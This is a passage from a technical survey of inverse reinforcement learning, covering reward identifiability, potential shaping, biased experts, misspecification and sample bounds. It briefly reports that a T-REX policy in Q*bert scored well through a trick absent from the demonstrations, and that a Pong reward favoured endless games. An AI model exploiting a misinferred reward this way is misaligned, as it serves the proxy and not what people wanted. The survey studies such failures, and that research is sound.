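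The rankings also depended on whether the demonstrations came from a trained agent or a person. With the absorbing state in place, AIRL's reward worked best with trained agents as experts, and GAIL's worked best with people. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, the discriminator did better when it did not use the expert's actions. The main benchmark comparisons for GAIL, AIRL and IQ-Learn all used trained agents as experts, so they are weak evidence about which method to choose for learning from people.

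## Which rewards the demonstrations leave possible, from 2016

AIRL learned a reward that carried over to a changed environment only when Fu and colleagues limited what the reward could depend on. More demonstrations would not have removed the need for that limit, because even a learner that knows the expert's policy and the transition function exactly can't work out the reward in general. An optimal expert reveals which action is best in each state but not by how much, so doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them leaves the expert's policy unchanged. A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because the action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. But they compare total future rewards, and don't show how much of each total comes immediately and how much comes later.

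Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished harmless from harmful ambiguity about the reward. Rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant are harmless to confuse, because they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. The harmful kind involves rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour in one environment but not in another. For example, if an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, there may also be a smaller reward at square y on that path, which only a different maze could reveal.

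### Potential shaping

One source of harmful ambiguity is potential shaping, the reward shaping that AIRL tries to separate out. It adds $\gamma F(s')-F(s)$ to the reward, where $F$ is the potential. The 1999 proof that this leaves optimal policies unchanged holds in every environment, but only if the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Many learned rewards are instead tables indexed by state and action, whose values include the shaping term for the state each action led to in the original environment.

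Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while action b gives 0 and leads to state Y. Leaving either state gives 0 and ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted. Shaping this reward with a potential of −2 at X and 0 elsewhere changes the reward for a to −1 and the reward for leaving X to 2, while b and leaving Y still give 0. Each path has the same total reward as before, so it is impossible to tell the two reward functions apart from any number of demonstrations. Now suppose the destinations are swapped, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

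| | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|
| Original, true reward | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Original, shaped reward | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Swapped, true reward | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Swapped, shaped reward | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The true reward still favours a, but the shaped reward now favours b. A soft-optimal expert with an entropy bonus of weight 1 takes a on 73% of trips in both environments, while a learner that plans with the shaped reward takes b on 95% of trips in the new one. Recomputing the shaping for the new destinations would have prevented the error, but the learner can't do that because it has no information that its reward contains any shaping.

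Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert. If the entropy bonus has a known weight of 1, these are the rewards

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. This is soft value iteration solved for the reward, as in IQ-Learn, with $\log\pi_E+v$ in place of $Q$. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any choice of $v$ the resulting reward has $v$ as its soft value function and the expert's policy as its soft-optimal policy.

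With 20 states and 4 actions, the learner has 80 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 60 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 20 missing numbers are the values of $v$, and the demonstrations contain no information about them.

### What a second environment adds

Amin and Singh studied a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an optimal expert. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state and that the learner can set any transitions. Such a learner can recover the reward to any accuracy, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

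The learner starts by pairing off the states and letting the expert choose, within each pair, between staying and moving to the other state. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the expert's favourite state and another seven to find its least favourite. For each remaining state, the learner then offers the expert a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The $\alpha$ at which the expert switches its choice gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner runs a binary search for this $\alpha$ on all the states at once, so about 20 environments in total give an accuracy of 0.01. For $d$ states and accuracy $\varepsilon$, the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

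Few experimenters have that much control. For those who can choose only from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with different walls, Amin and Singh analyze a greedy rule that picks the environment certain to eliminate the most candidate rewards. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes with one reward of 10, five rewards of 1, and zeros elsewhere. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

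For a soft-optimal expert, two environments are typically enough. In the example with X and Y, let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be the rewards for the two actions, and $x$ and $y$ the rewards for leaving X and Y. The expert's 73% preference for a in the original environment means $r_a+x-r_b-y=1$. The same preference after the swap means $r_a+y-r_b-x=1$. Adding the equations gives $r_a-r_b=1$, and subtracting them gives $x=y$, which rules out the shaped reward. Each step's rewards can still shift by a constant, but this never affects a choice.

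A second discount factor can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. If rewards on the second step count for half, the shaped reward gives a total of $-1+\frac12\times2=0$ for a and 0 for b, so an expert with that reward would choose each action equally often. An expert with the true reward would still take a on 73% of trips.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but have different discounts or transitions. Together they determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

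$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

has no solutions except those in which $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new reward. The road-and-ditch task satisfies the condition when the controls are swapped, and also when only the discount changes. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of both policies, however. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

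A single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies soft-optimal experts in deterministic environments with a finite horizon and a reward that stays the same at every step. The expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches, which helps to separate immediate from future reward. In the ten-step road-and-ditch task, the expert steers with probability 50% at the last step, so both actions must earn the same on the road. At the ninth step the probability is 73%, so a step on the road must be worth 1 more than a step in the ditch.

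Cao and colleagues extended this result to random transitions. They showed that it fails when every path alternates between two groups of states, because adding $c$ to the rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from those in the other changes no decision. In a deterministic environment, the result holds if the expert can reach every state and can return to the start by routes whose lengths have no common factor. If the return routes take two and three steps and all other states are one step from the start, a horizon of seven is enough.

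Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does, also removes much of the ambiguity. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues prove that the chain condition in AIRL's theorem is necessary as well as sufficient. In random environments, there must also be enough actions with different effects. But the assumption has to be true. In the example with X and Y, a state-only reward of 1 at X fits the original demonstrations perfectly but leads to the wrong action after the swap, because the expert cared about the action itself.

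### The feasible reward set

Instead of picking a reward, a learner can try to describe all of those that fit. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues characterised this feasible reward set for an optimal expert in 2021. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write its members as

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+A(s,a),$$

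where $V$ is any function of the state, $A$ is zero for the actions that the expert takes, and $A$ can be zero or any negative number for the others. Compared with the soft-optimal case, the known term $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ has given way to unknown penalties for the actions the expert avoids.

In the road-and-ditch example with $\gamma=0.9$, the true reward has $V=0$ on the road, $V=-10$ in the ditch and $A=-9$ for drifting off the road. Keeping $A=-9$ but setting $V=0$ everywhere gives the shaped reward, which the demonstrations also leave possible and which sends a learner into the ditch when someone swaps the controls.

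A learner has to estimate the set from samples. In 2023 Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli considered one that can query a simulator and the expert in any state. They proved that the number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions. Sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this, and no method can do substantially better. Planning for one known reward with the same simulator takes a number of samples that grows as $SA$, not $S^2A$. The extra factor arises because the estimated transitions must be accurate enough for every candidate reward at once.

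Zhao, Wang and Bai concluded in 2023 that inverse reinforcement learning isn't much harder than standard reinforcement learning. They gave algorithms for a fixed dataset and for a learner that explores, both of which need only polynomial numbers of samples and computing steps, and proved nearly matching lower bounds. The learned rewards also transfer to a new environment if it is similar enough to the old one. The algorithms efficiently estimate the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, but even a perfect estimate of that set contains rewards that imply different optimal behavior in other environments.

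### The average of the rewards that fit

A learner that has to act in a new environment must choose a policy without knowing which reward in the set is correct. It could plan with any one of them and risk choosing the wrong one, or guard against the worst one, which may be overcautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to plan with an average over the set, as Bayesian IRL does.

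The result depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir had suggested a uniform prior over rewards of limited size. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior isn't neutral, because even before any demonstrations it makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. They instead limit the size of $V$ and $A$, with a scaling that makes every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal in the original environment.

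For an optimal expert, the average, or centroid, is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In unvisited states, the estimator gives every action $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, up to scale and a constant.

The learner can estimate these rewards from recordings alone. If an optimal expert visits 20 states, each of which appears in at least 10% of trajectories, 60 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. Learning from a soft-optimal expert takes many more trajectories because the learner has to estimate probabilities. With 20 states, 4 actions and no action rarer than 10%, the bound requires about 490,000 trajectories to estimate every reward to within 0.5.

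However, the centroid largely rewards the learner for repeating the expert's actions. On the road-and-ditch task with $\gamma=0.9$, the centroid reward is 1 for steering on the road, 0 for drifting there and 0.5 for either action in the ditch. With the controls swapped, steering into the ditch at once has a return of $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, while drifting along the road forever has a return of 0. The learner therefore drives into the ditch, as a cloned policy would.

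Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reversed the directions of movement. Planning with the centroid produced behaviour similar to that of a policy designed to repeat the expert's state-action visits as closely as possible. The centroid is a reasonable compromise when no more information is available, but it doesn't recover what the expert wanted.

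### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the learner that can get more information. This learner requests demonstrations in one environment at a time from a fixed list. This setup suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled person for each demonstration. The reward is linear in known features, and the expert is soft-optimal with a known entropy weight.

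For each environment, the method computes how strongly the soft-optimal policy responds to small changes in the reward weights. Changes that have no effect on the policy, such as potential shaping, are invisible there. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Request demonstrations in each environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. From then on, choose the environment that would reveal the most about weights that the earlier demonstrations left uncertain, and re-estimate the reward after each round.

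In the example with X and Y, an observer can never learn whether reward has moved from a to X by watching more trips in the original environment, but can learn it from a single observation of the swapped environment.

The analysis extends the fast rates that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for a single environment. Let $n$ be the number of rounds and $m$ the number of demonstrations in each. If the first phase takes at most half the rounds and $m$ isn't too large, the performance gap in every listed environment is, with high probability, at most of order

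$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward weights that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related quantity that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The gap includes the entropy bonus. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which measures how much behaviour there depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce it.

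In one experiment, the expert navigated 100 random mazes with three goals. A learner that actively chose mazes, without the first phase, learned as much from 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn learned from 100. The active learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that the squares it can reach all have the same reward.

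In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of ten environments. They gave each method 100 demonstrations, tested it in 1,000 unseen environments, and recorded its largest performance gap. The table shows these gaps multiplied by 100, for lists whose environments differed from one another to similar degrees (even) or to varying degrees (uneven).

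| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, active choice without first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, active choice with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy trained for robustness (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL reward, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

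The first phase, which the guarantee requires, slightly worsened the results. More importantly, a reward learned in one environment did worse in unseen environments than a cloned policy, even though the learner could use the reward to plan anew in each one. But rewards learned from demonstrations in several environments did better than RIME, which trains a single policy to handle varied dynamics.

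This evidence supports a narrower version of Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies, though the experiments are small and their experts fit the assumed model exactly. The claim holds for the expert's true reward. It also holds for an inferred reward if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different environments, or if a correct assumption about the reward makes up for the lack of such variety. With one environment and no such assumption, there is no general reason to expect an inferred reward to transfer better than a policy. Google's route data probably avoided much of this problem because it covered trips to many destinations, each of which poses a different planning problem.

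### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

A learner that can't choose its environments can still stop before it has to guess. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a method for doing this without inferring a reward. It uses ordinary demonstrations from the old environment and recordings, showing states but not actions, of the same expert in the new one, such as dashcam videos from another city.

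The learner finds every policy in its class that agrees with all the demonstrations, picks one to follow, and selects a small group of the others as validators. At each step, it stops if any validator would act differently from the policy it is following. It never measures how far the dynamics have shifted. For example, if all the demonstrations stay on the road, policies that would steer in a ditch and policies that would drift there fit equally well. If gusts in the new environment blow the car into a ditch, the learner can stop there because these policies disagree.

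A symmetry argument shows that a few validators are enough. If $K$ validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over policies, then on any recorded trajectory, the chance that the challenger is the only one to disagree first is at most $1/(K+1)$. A minimax argument then gives a way to choose validators that works, on average, against every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's own.

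Goel and colleagues prove two guarantees for deterministic policies when the policy class contains the expert's policy. The learner rarely stops in the old environment, and its cost before stopping in the new one is little more than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule. With a million candidate policies and 58,000 trajectories of each kind, there is a 95% probability that the learner stops in at most 7% of runs in the old environment and that its extra cost in the new one is at most 28% of the largest possible total. The horizon does not separately affect these figures. For experts who act at random, the number of demonstrations must grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the deterministic case.

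The main results also assume that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. A driver who adjusts to changed controls would violate this assumption, and Goel and colleagues' guarantees weaken as the two policies diverge. The guarantees also limit how often the learner stops in the new environment only if the shift is small, so after a large change the learner may stop on almost every trip.

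## Learning from experts who make mistakes, from 2018

Many rewards can explain even a perfect expert's behaviour, and most experts aren't perfect. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student plans well might infer that the student likes losing sleep over missed deadlines. One that accounts for how often people underestimate their work would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. The learners draw different conclusions from the same behaviour because they have different models of how the student turns a reward into actions.

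### The same behaviour, opposite rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without such a model. They describe the expert as a pair of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The learner knows the expert's policy $\pi_E$ in every state and looks for pairs with $p(R)=\pi_E$.

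On the road-and-ditch task, a rational planner with a reward of −1 per step in the ditch always steers. An anti-rational planner, which picks the worst policy for its reward, also always steers if its reward is +1 per step in the ditch. An indifferent planner that steers whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero, fits the same behavior. A learner that accepted the anti-rational explanation and then planned well for the +1 reward would drive into the ditch.

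Any reward can explain the expert's behavior when paired with some planner, because the planner can ignore the reward. Watching the expert in more environments no longer helps, though it did when the learner knew that the expert was optimal. For any policy the learner chooses, there is a reward that fits the expert's behavior and makes the policy's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

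A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the expert's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair is the policy plus a few symbols, which makes it about as simple as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the correct pair also adds only a few symbols to that pair.

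The claim that any reward fits is trivially true, but the claims about simplicity hold only in programming languages where these conversions are short. A contrived language could represent the correct pair by a single symbol. Similar lengths also don't imply similar probabilities, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. But nothing guarantees that the correct pair is shorter than its reversal, so a learner that relied on those few bits would be choosing between them based on an arbitrary feature of the language.

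Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the indifferent one. It would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. People disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular judgement adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the argument about reversed pairs doesn't depend on it.

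"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observing behaviour. Knowing how the expert's mind works would help only partly. Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and think her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he will. An observer could tell from her decision procedure whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the observer already knew what each part of the procedure stood for.

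### Learning the expert's biases

Shah and colleagues respond by assuming that the expert plans in the same simple way across similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks. It still allows the reversed pair, so they also assume either that the expert is close to optimal or that the learner knows the expert's reward in some of the tasks.

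The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. If some rewards are known, the learner trains the network on those tasks until it predicts the expert's actions. The learner then freezes the network and adjusts the reward in each new task until the network predicts the expert's actions there too. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the expert's actions.

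Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated expert. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The overconfident expert thinks that moves are more likely to succeed than they are, and the impulsive one gives in to nearby rewards without having foreseen that it would.

| Expert | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noise only | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns from near-optimality | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
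|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and impulsive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average results, but the network's imprecision lowered the score by about ten points when the expert was optimal. Ignoring the expert's overconfidence hurt results less than using a network to learn it, but ignoring noise hurt them severely. The version without known rewards needed to assume that the expert was near-optimal, and it scored only 2.6% when the network didn't start from optimal behaviour.

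A designer may know what kind of bias an expert has without knowing how strong it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a learner that models this kind of bias often makes much better inferences than one that assumes random noise, even when it assumes the wrong strength.

### Harmless and harmful errors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the learner's model of the expert are harmless. Suppose the expert uses a rule $g$ to turn the true reward $R^*$ into a policy, but the learner assumes a rule $f$. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The error is harmless in a strict sense if $R_h$ ranks all policies in the same order as $R^*$, and in a weaker sense if the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

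| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | None | None |
| Noisy expert (Ramachandran and Amir's formula) | Any rule that makes the best actions the most frequent | Wrong noise level |
| Soft-optimal expert | No simple description | Wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

For example, suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes on 60% of trips, however large the difference. The noisy model correctly infers that the driver prefers the faster route, but its estimated weight on travel time is 0.41 per minute if the routes differ by one minute and 0.04 if they differ by ten.

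None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities in either sense. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give a slightly wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that the error can be large. They measure the distance between two rewards in three steps:

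1. Replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
2. Scale both to length 1, unless they are zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, two nonzero rewards point 60 degrees apart. The ordinary distance between rewards would be misleading, because doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together despite ranking policies in opposite orders.

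By this measure, any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. Suppose an action gives a reward of −199 now and 200 one step later, while the alternative gives nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$ the action is worth −1, so an optimal expert declines it. A learner that assumes $\gamma=0.999$ would value it at +0.8 under the true reward and therefore reject that reward. This example depends on large rewards that nearly cancel. If the delayed reward were at most 10, the same error would change the action's value by at most 0.09.

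Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. Under the noisy model, a driver with a weight of 0.01 per minute takes a route that is one minute shorter on 50.25% of trips, and a driver with a weight of −0.01 does so on 49.75%, so opposite rewards produce behaviour that differs by only half a percentage point. Confusing these rewards matters little if the driver hardly cares about time, but a great deal if the driver cares and chooses carelessly. The distance doesn't reflect how much the driver cares, because it scales every reward to the same length. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, if the true reward is within the limits.

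### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct a case where a tiny error in the model of the expert ruins the inference, but they consider it unlikely in practice. An expert chooses a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn more if a hidden parameter $\theta$ is near 0, and high numbers earn more if it is near 1. The learner sees the expert choose 1 once and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But if $\theta$ is below 0.001, the real expert enormously overvalues a tiny interval around 1. A learner who knew this would infer from the same choice that $\theta$ is near 0.

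Shrinking the interval makes the model error as small as desired, while the error in $\theta$ stays as large as possible. However, the quirk has to be exactly where the recorded action falls. In this example, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert and the model is 0.01, an expert with the quirk picks a number in the interval only about once in 2,000 choices.

Hong and colleagues' condition for avoiding such cases is that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the expert and the model. Roughly, an action that loses favour as a parameter rises must not regain it later. If $c$ measures the strength of the concavity, then

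$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate and $\tilde\pi$ is the model's policy for the true parameters $\theta^*$. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. Concavity means that moving from $\theta^*$ to the best-fitting $\tilde\theta$ improves the model's average log-probability by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance. But no model can predict the expert better than the expert's own probabilities do, so the improvement can't exceed the divergence.

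The condition can fail even in simple tasks. In one 3-by-3 grid, moving up is the best action when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Their simulated experts underestimated randomness, overvalued the near future, misjudged the spacecraft's thrust or were still learning. The reward error consistently shrank as the divergence did. They also cloned a policy from ten people's play. As they moved the learner's model towards this policy in steps, the reward error again fell.

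This is encouraging about common human biases, but each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so potential shaping had little chance to cause trouble. The theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems, and that a small distance between parameters doesn't guarantee similar rankings of policies.

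### Ranked demonstrations

A learner can also do without a model of the expert's planning if someone ranks the demonstrations. Suppose a driver's trips take 14, 12 and 11 minutes, and the driver ranks the shorter ones higher. A reward function that fits this ranking will give a higher score to a 10-minute trip, even though the driver never made one. MWAL could also beat its expert, but the designer had to specify which features were good.

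Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call their method T-REX. It trains a neural network $\hat r$ to predict which of two trajectories ranks higher, using

$$\Pr(\tau_j\text{ ranks above }\tau_i)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}.$$

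The method needs no action labels, and training the reward requires no planner or simulator. It gets thousands of comparisons from a dozen demonstrations by comparing short excerpts, assuming that an excerpt from a better trajectory is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward. The ranking rules out the reversed reward if the person ranks trajectories by what they want. That condition is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

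For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues (2019) used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, and it also outscored GAIL in all seven. But a high score doesn't prove that the learner inferred the right goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted scores for play better than the demonstrations, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick absent from the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

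Paid workers who watched videos of the same demonstrations ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations from novice human players and true rankings, it beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

Rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good but at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, instead ask the user for an upper bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible total. The learner keeps only the rewards that respect every bound:

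$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every } k,$$

where $d_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $d$ ranges over all achievable ones. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the bounds. Adding a value function as an extra unknown turns the maximum into linear constraints, so a linear program can search the set.

Suppose a trip has two legs, each with a shortcut that saves a minute. One driver knows only the first shortcut, and another knows only the second. Each driver is at most one minute slower than the best route, so the user declares a bound of one minute for both. No shortcut can then save more than a minute, or the driver who misses it would exceed the bound. But the bounds also allow a reward under which each shortcut loses a minute. Among the rewards that satisfy the bounds, Kim and colleagues pick the one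 under which the demonstrators beat a much worse baseline policy by the most. If the baseline takes neither shortcut, both shortcuts save a minute under the chosen reward, and the planner takes both. Maximum entropy IRL, applied to equal numbers of trips from each driver, would give neither shortcut any value because each is used half the time.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards, and the true reward stays in it as long as the declared bounds are correct. Kim and colleagues give two guarantees for an optimal policy that nobody has demonstrated. Under every reward in the set, that policy falls short of the best total by at most

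$$\min\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $d^*$ is its occupancy measure and the minimum is over all mixtures of the demonstrators and their bounds. This is useful if some mixture comes close to optimal behaviour. The other guarantee covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal. If every reward that makes the optimal policy fall short by more than $\delta$ would push some demonstrator past their bound, the shortfall is at most $\delta$. A finite number of suitable demonstrators is enough.

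In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. A flat reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so the test doesn't show that planning with the learned reward gives good behaviour.

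A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids that problem. Each of five demonstrators solved arithmetic tasks using one of five tools correctly and the others incorrectly. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model preferred the optimal response to a near-optimal one with at most one error. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, and a constant reward gave 50%.

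The method's main weakness is its bounds, which can exclude the true reward if they are too tight and rule out very little if they are too loose. When suitable bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance, which requires another way to judge the learner's performance.

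## How many demonstrations are needed, from 2020

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning takes the learner's error rate as given, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations are enough. The task that Ross and Bagnell used to prove the bound tight doesn't show this either. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning copies that task's expert perfectly after a single demonstration. In 2020 they looked for the minimax performance gap, the smallest gap that any method can guarantee on every task after $N$ demonstrations.

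### Finite state spaces

The analysis covers tasks with a finite number of states, $S$, and a cost between 0 and 1 per step. The expert may follow a different rule at each step, so its action in a state at step 5 reveals nothing about its action in that state at step 6. Cloning copies the expert's action where the demonstrations show one and chooses arbitrarily elsewhere.

If the expert is deterministic, the learner can err only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^N$, so it adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the expected error rate. This product is largest at $p=1/(N+1)$, where it is below $4/(9N)$. The expected error rate over $S$ states is therefore at most $4S/(9N)$, and the quadratic bound then gives a gap of order $SH^2/N$.

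No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The hard instance resembles the road-and-ditch task but has many kinds of road. At each step on the road, each of $S-2$ rare states comes up with probability $1/(N+1)$, and one common state comes up the rest of the time. The expert's action leads to a new draw from these states, while any other action leads permanently to the ditch. With 20 rare states, two actions, $H=100$ and $N=1{,}000$, the learner has no data on the current state at about 0.7% of steps, and at those steps it guesses wrong half the time. Its expected cost is about 16, while the expert's is zero. With 10,000 demonstrations and correspondingly rarer states, the cost is 1.8, and doubling the horizon then raises it to about 7.

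In the worst case, DAgger does no better than behavioral cloning, because querying the expert doesn't help on this task. A learner that takes any action other than the expert's lands in the ditch and learns nothing more in that episode. The most it can do is follow the expert's advice, which produces an ordinary demonstration.

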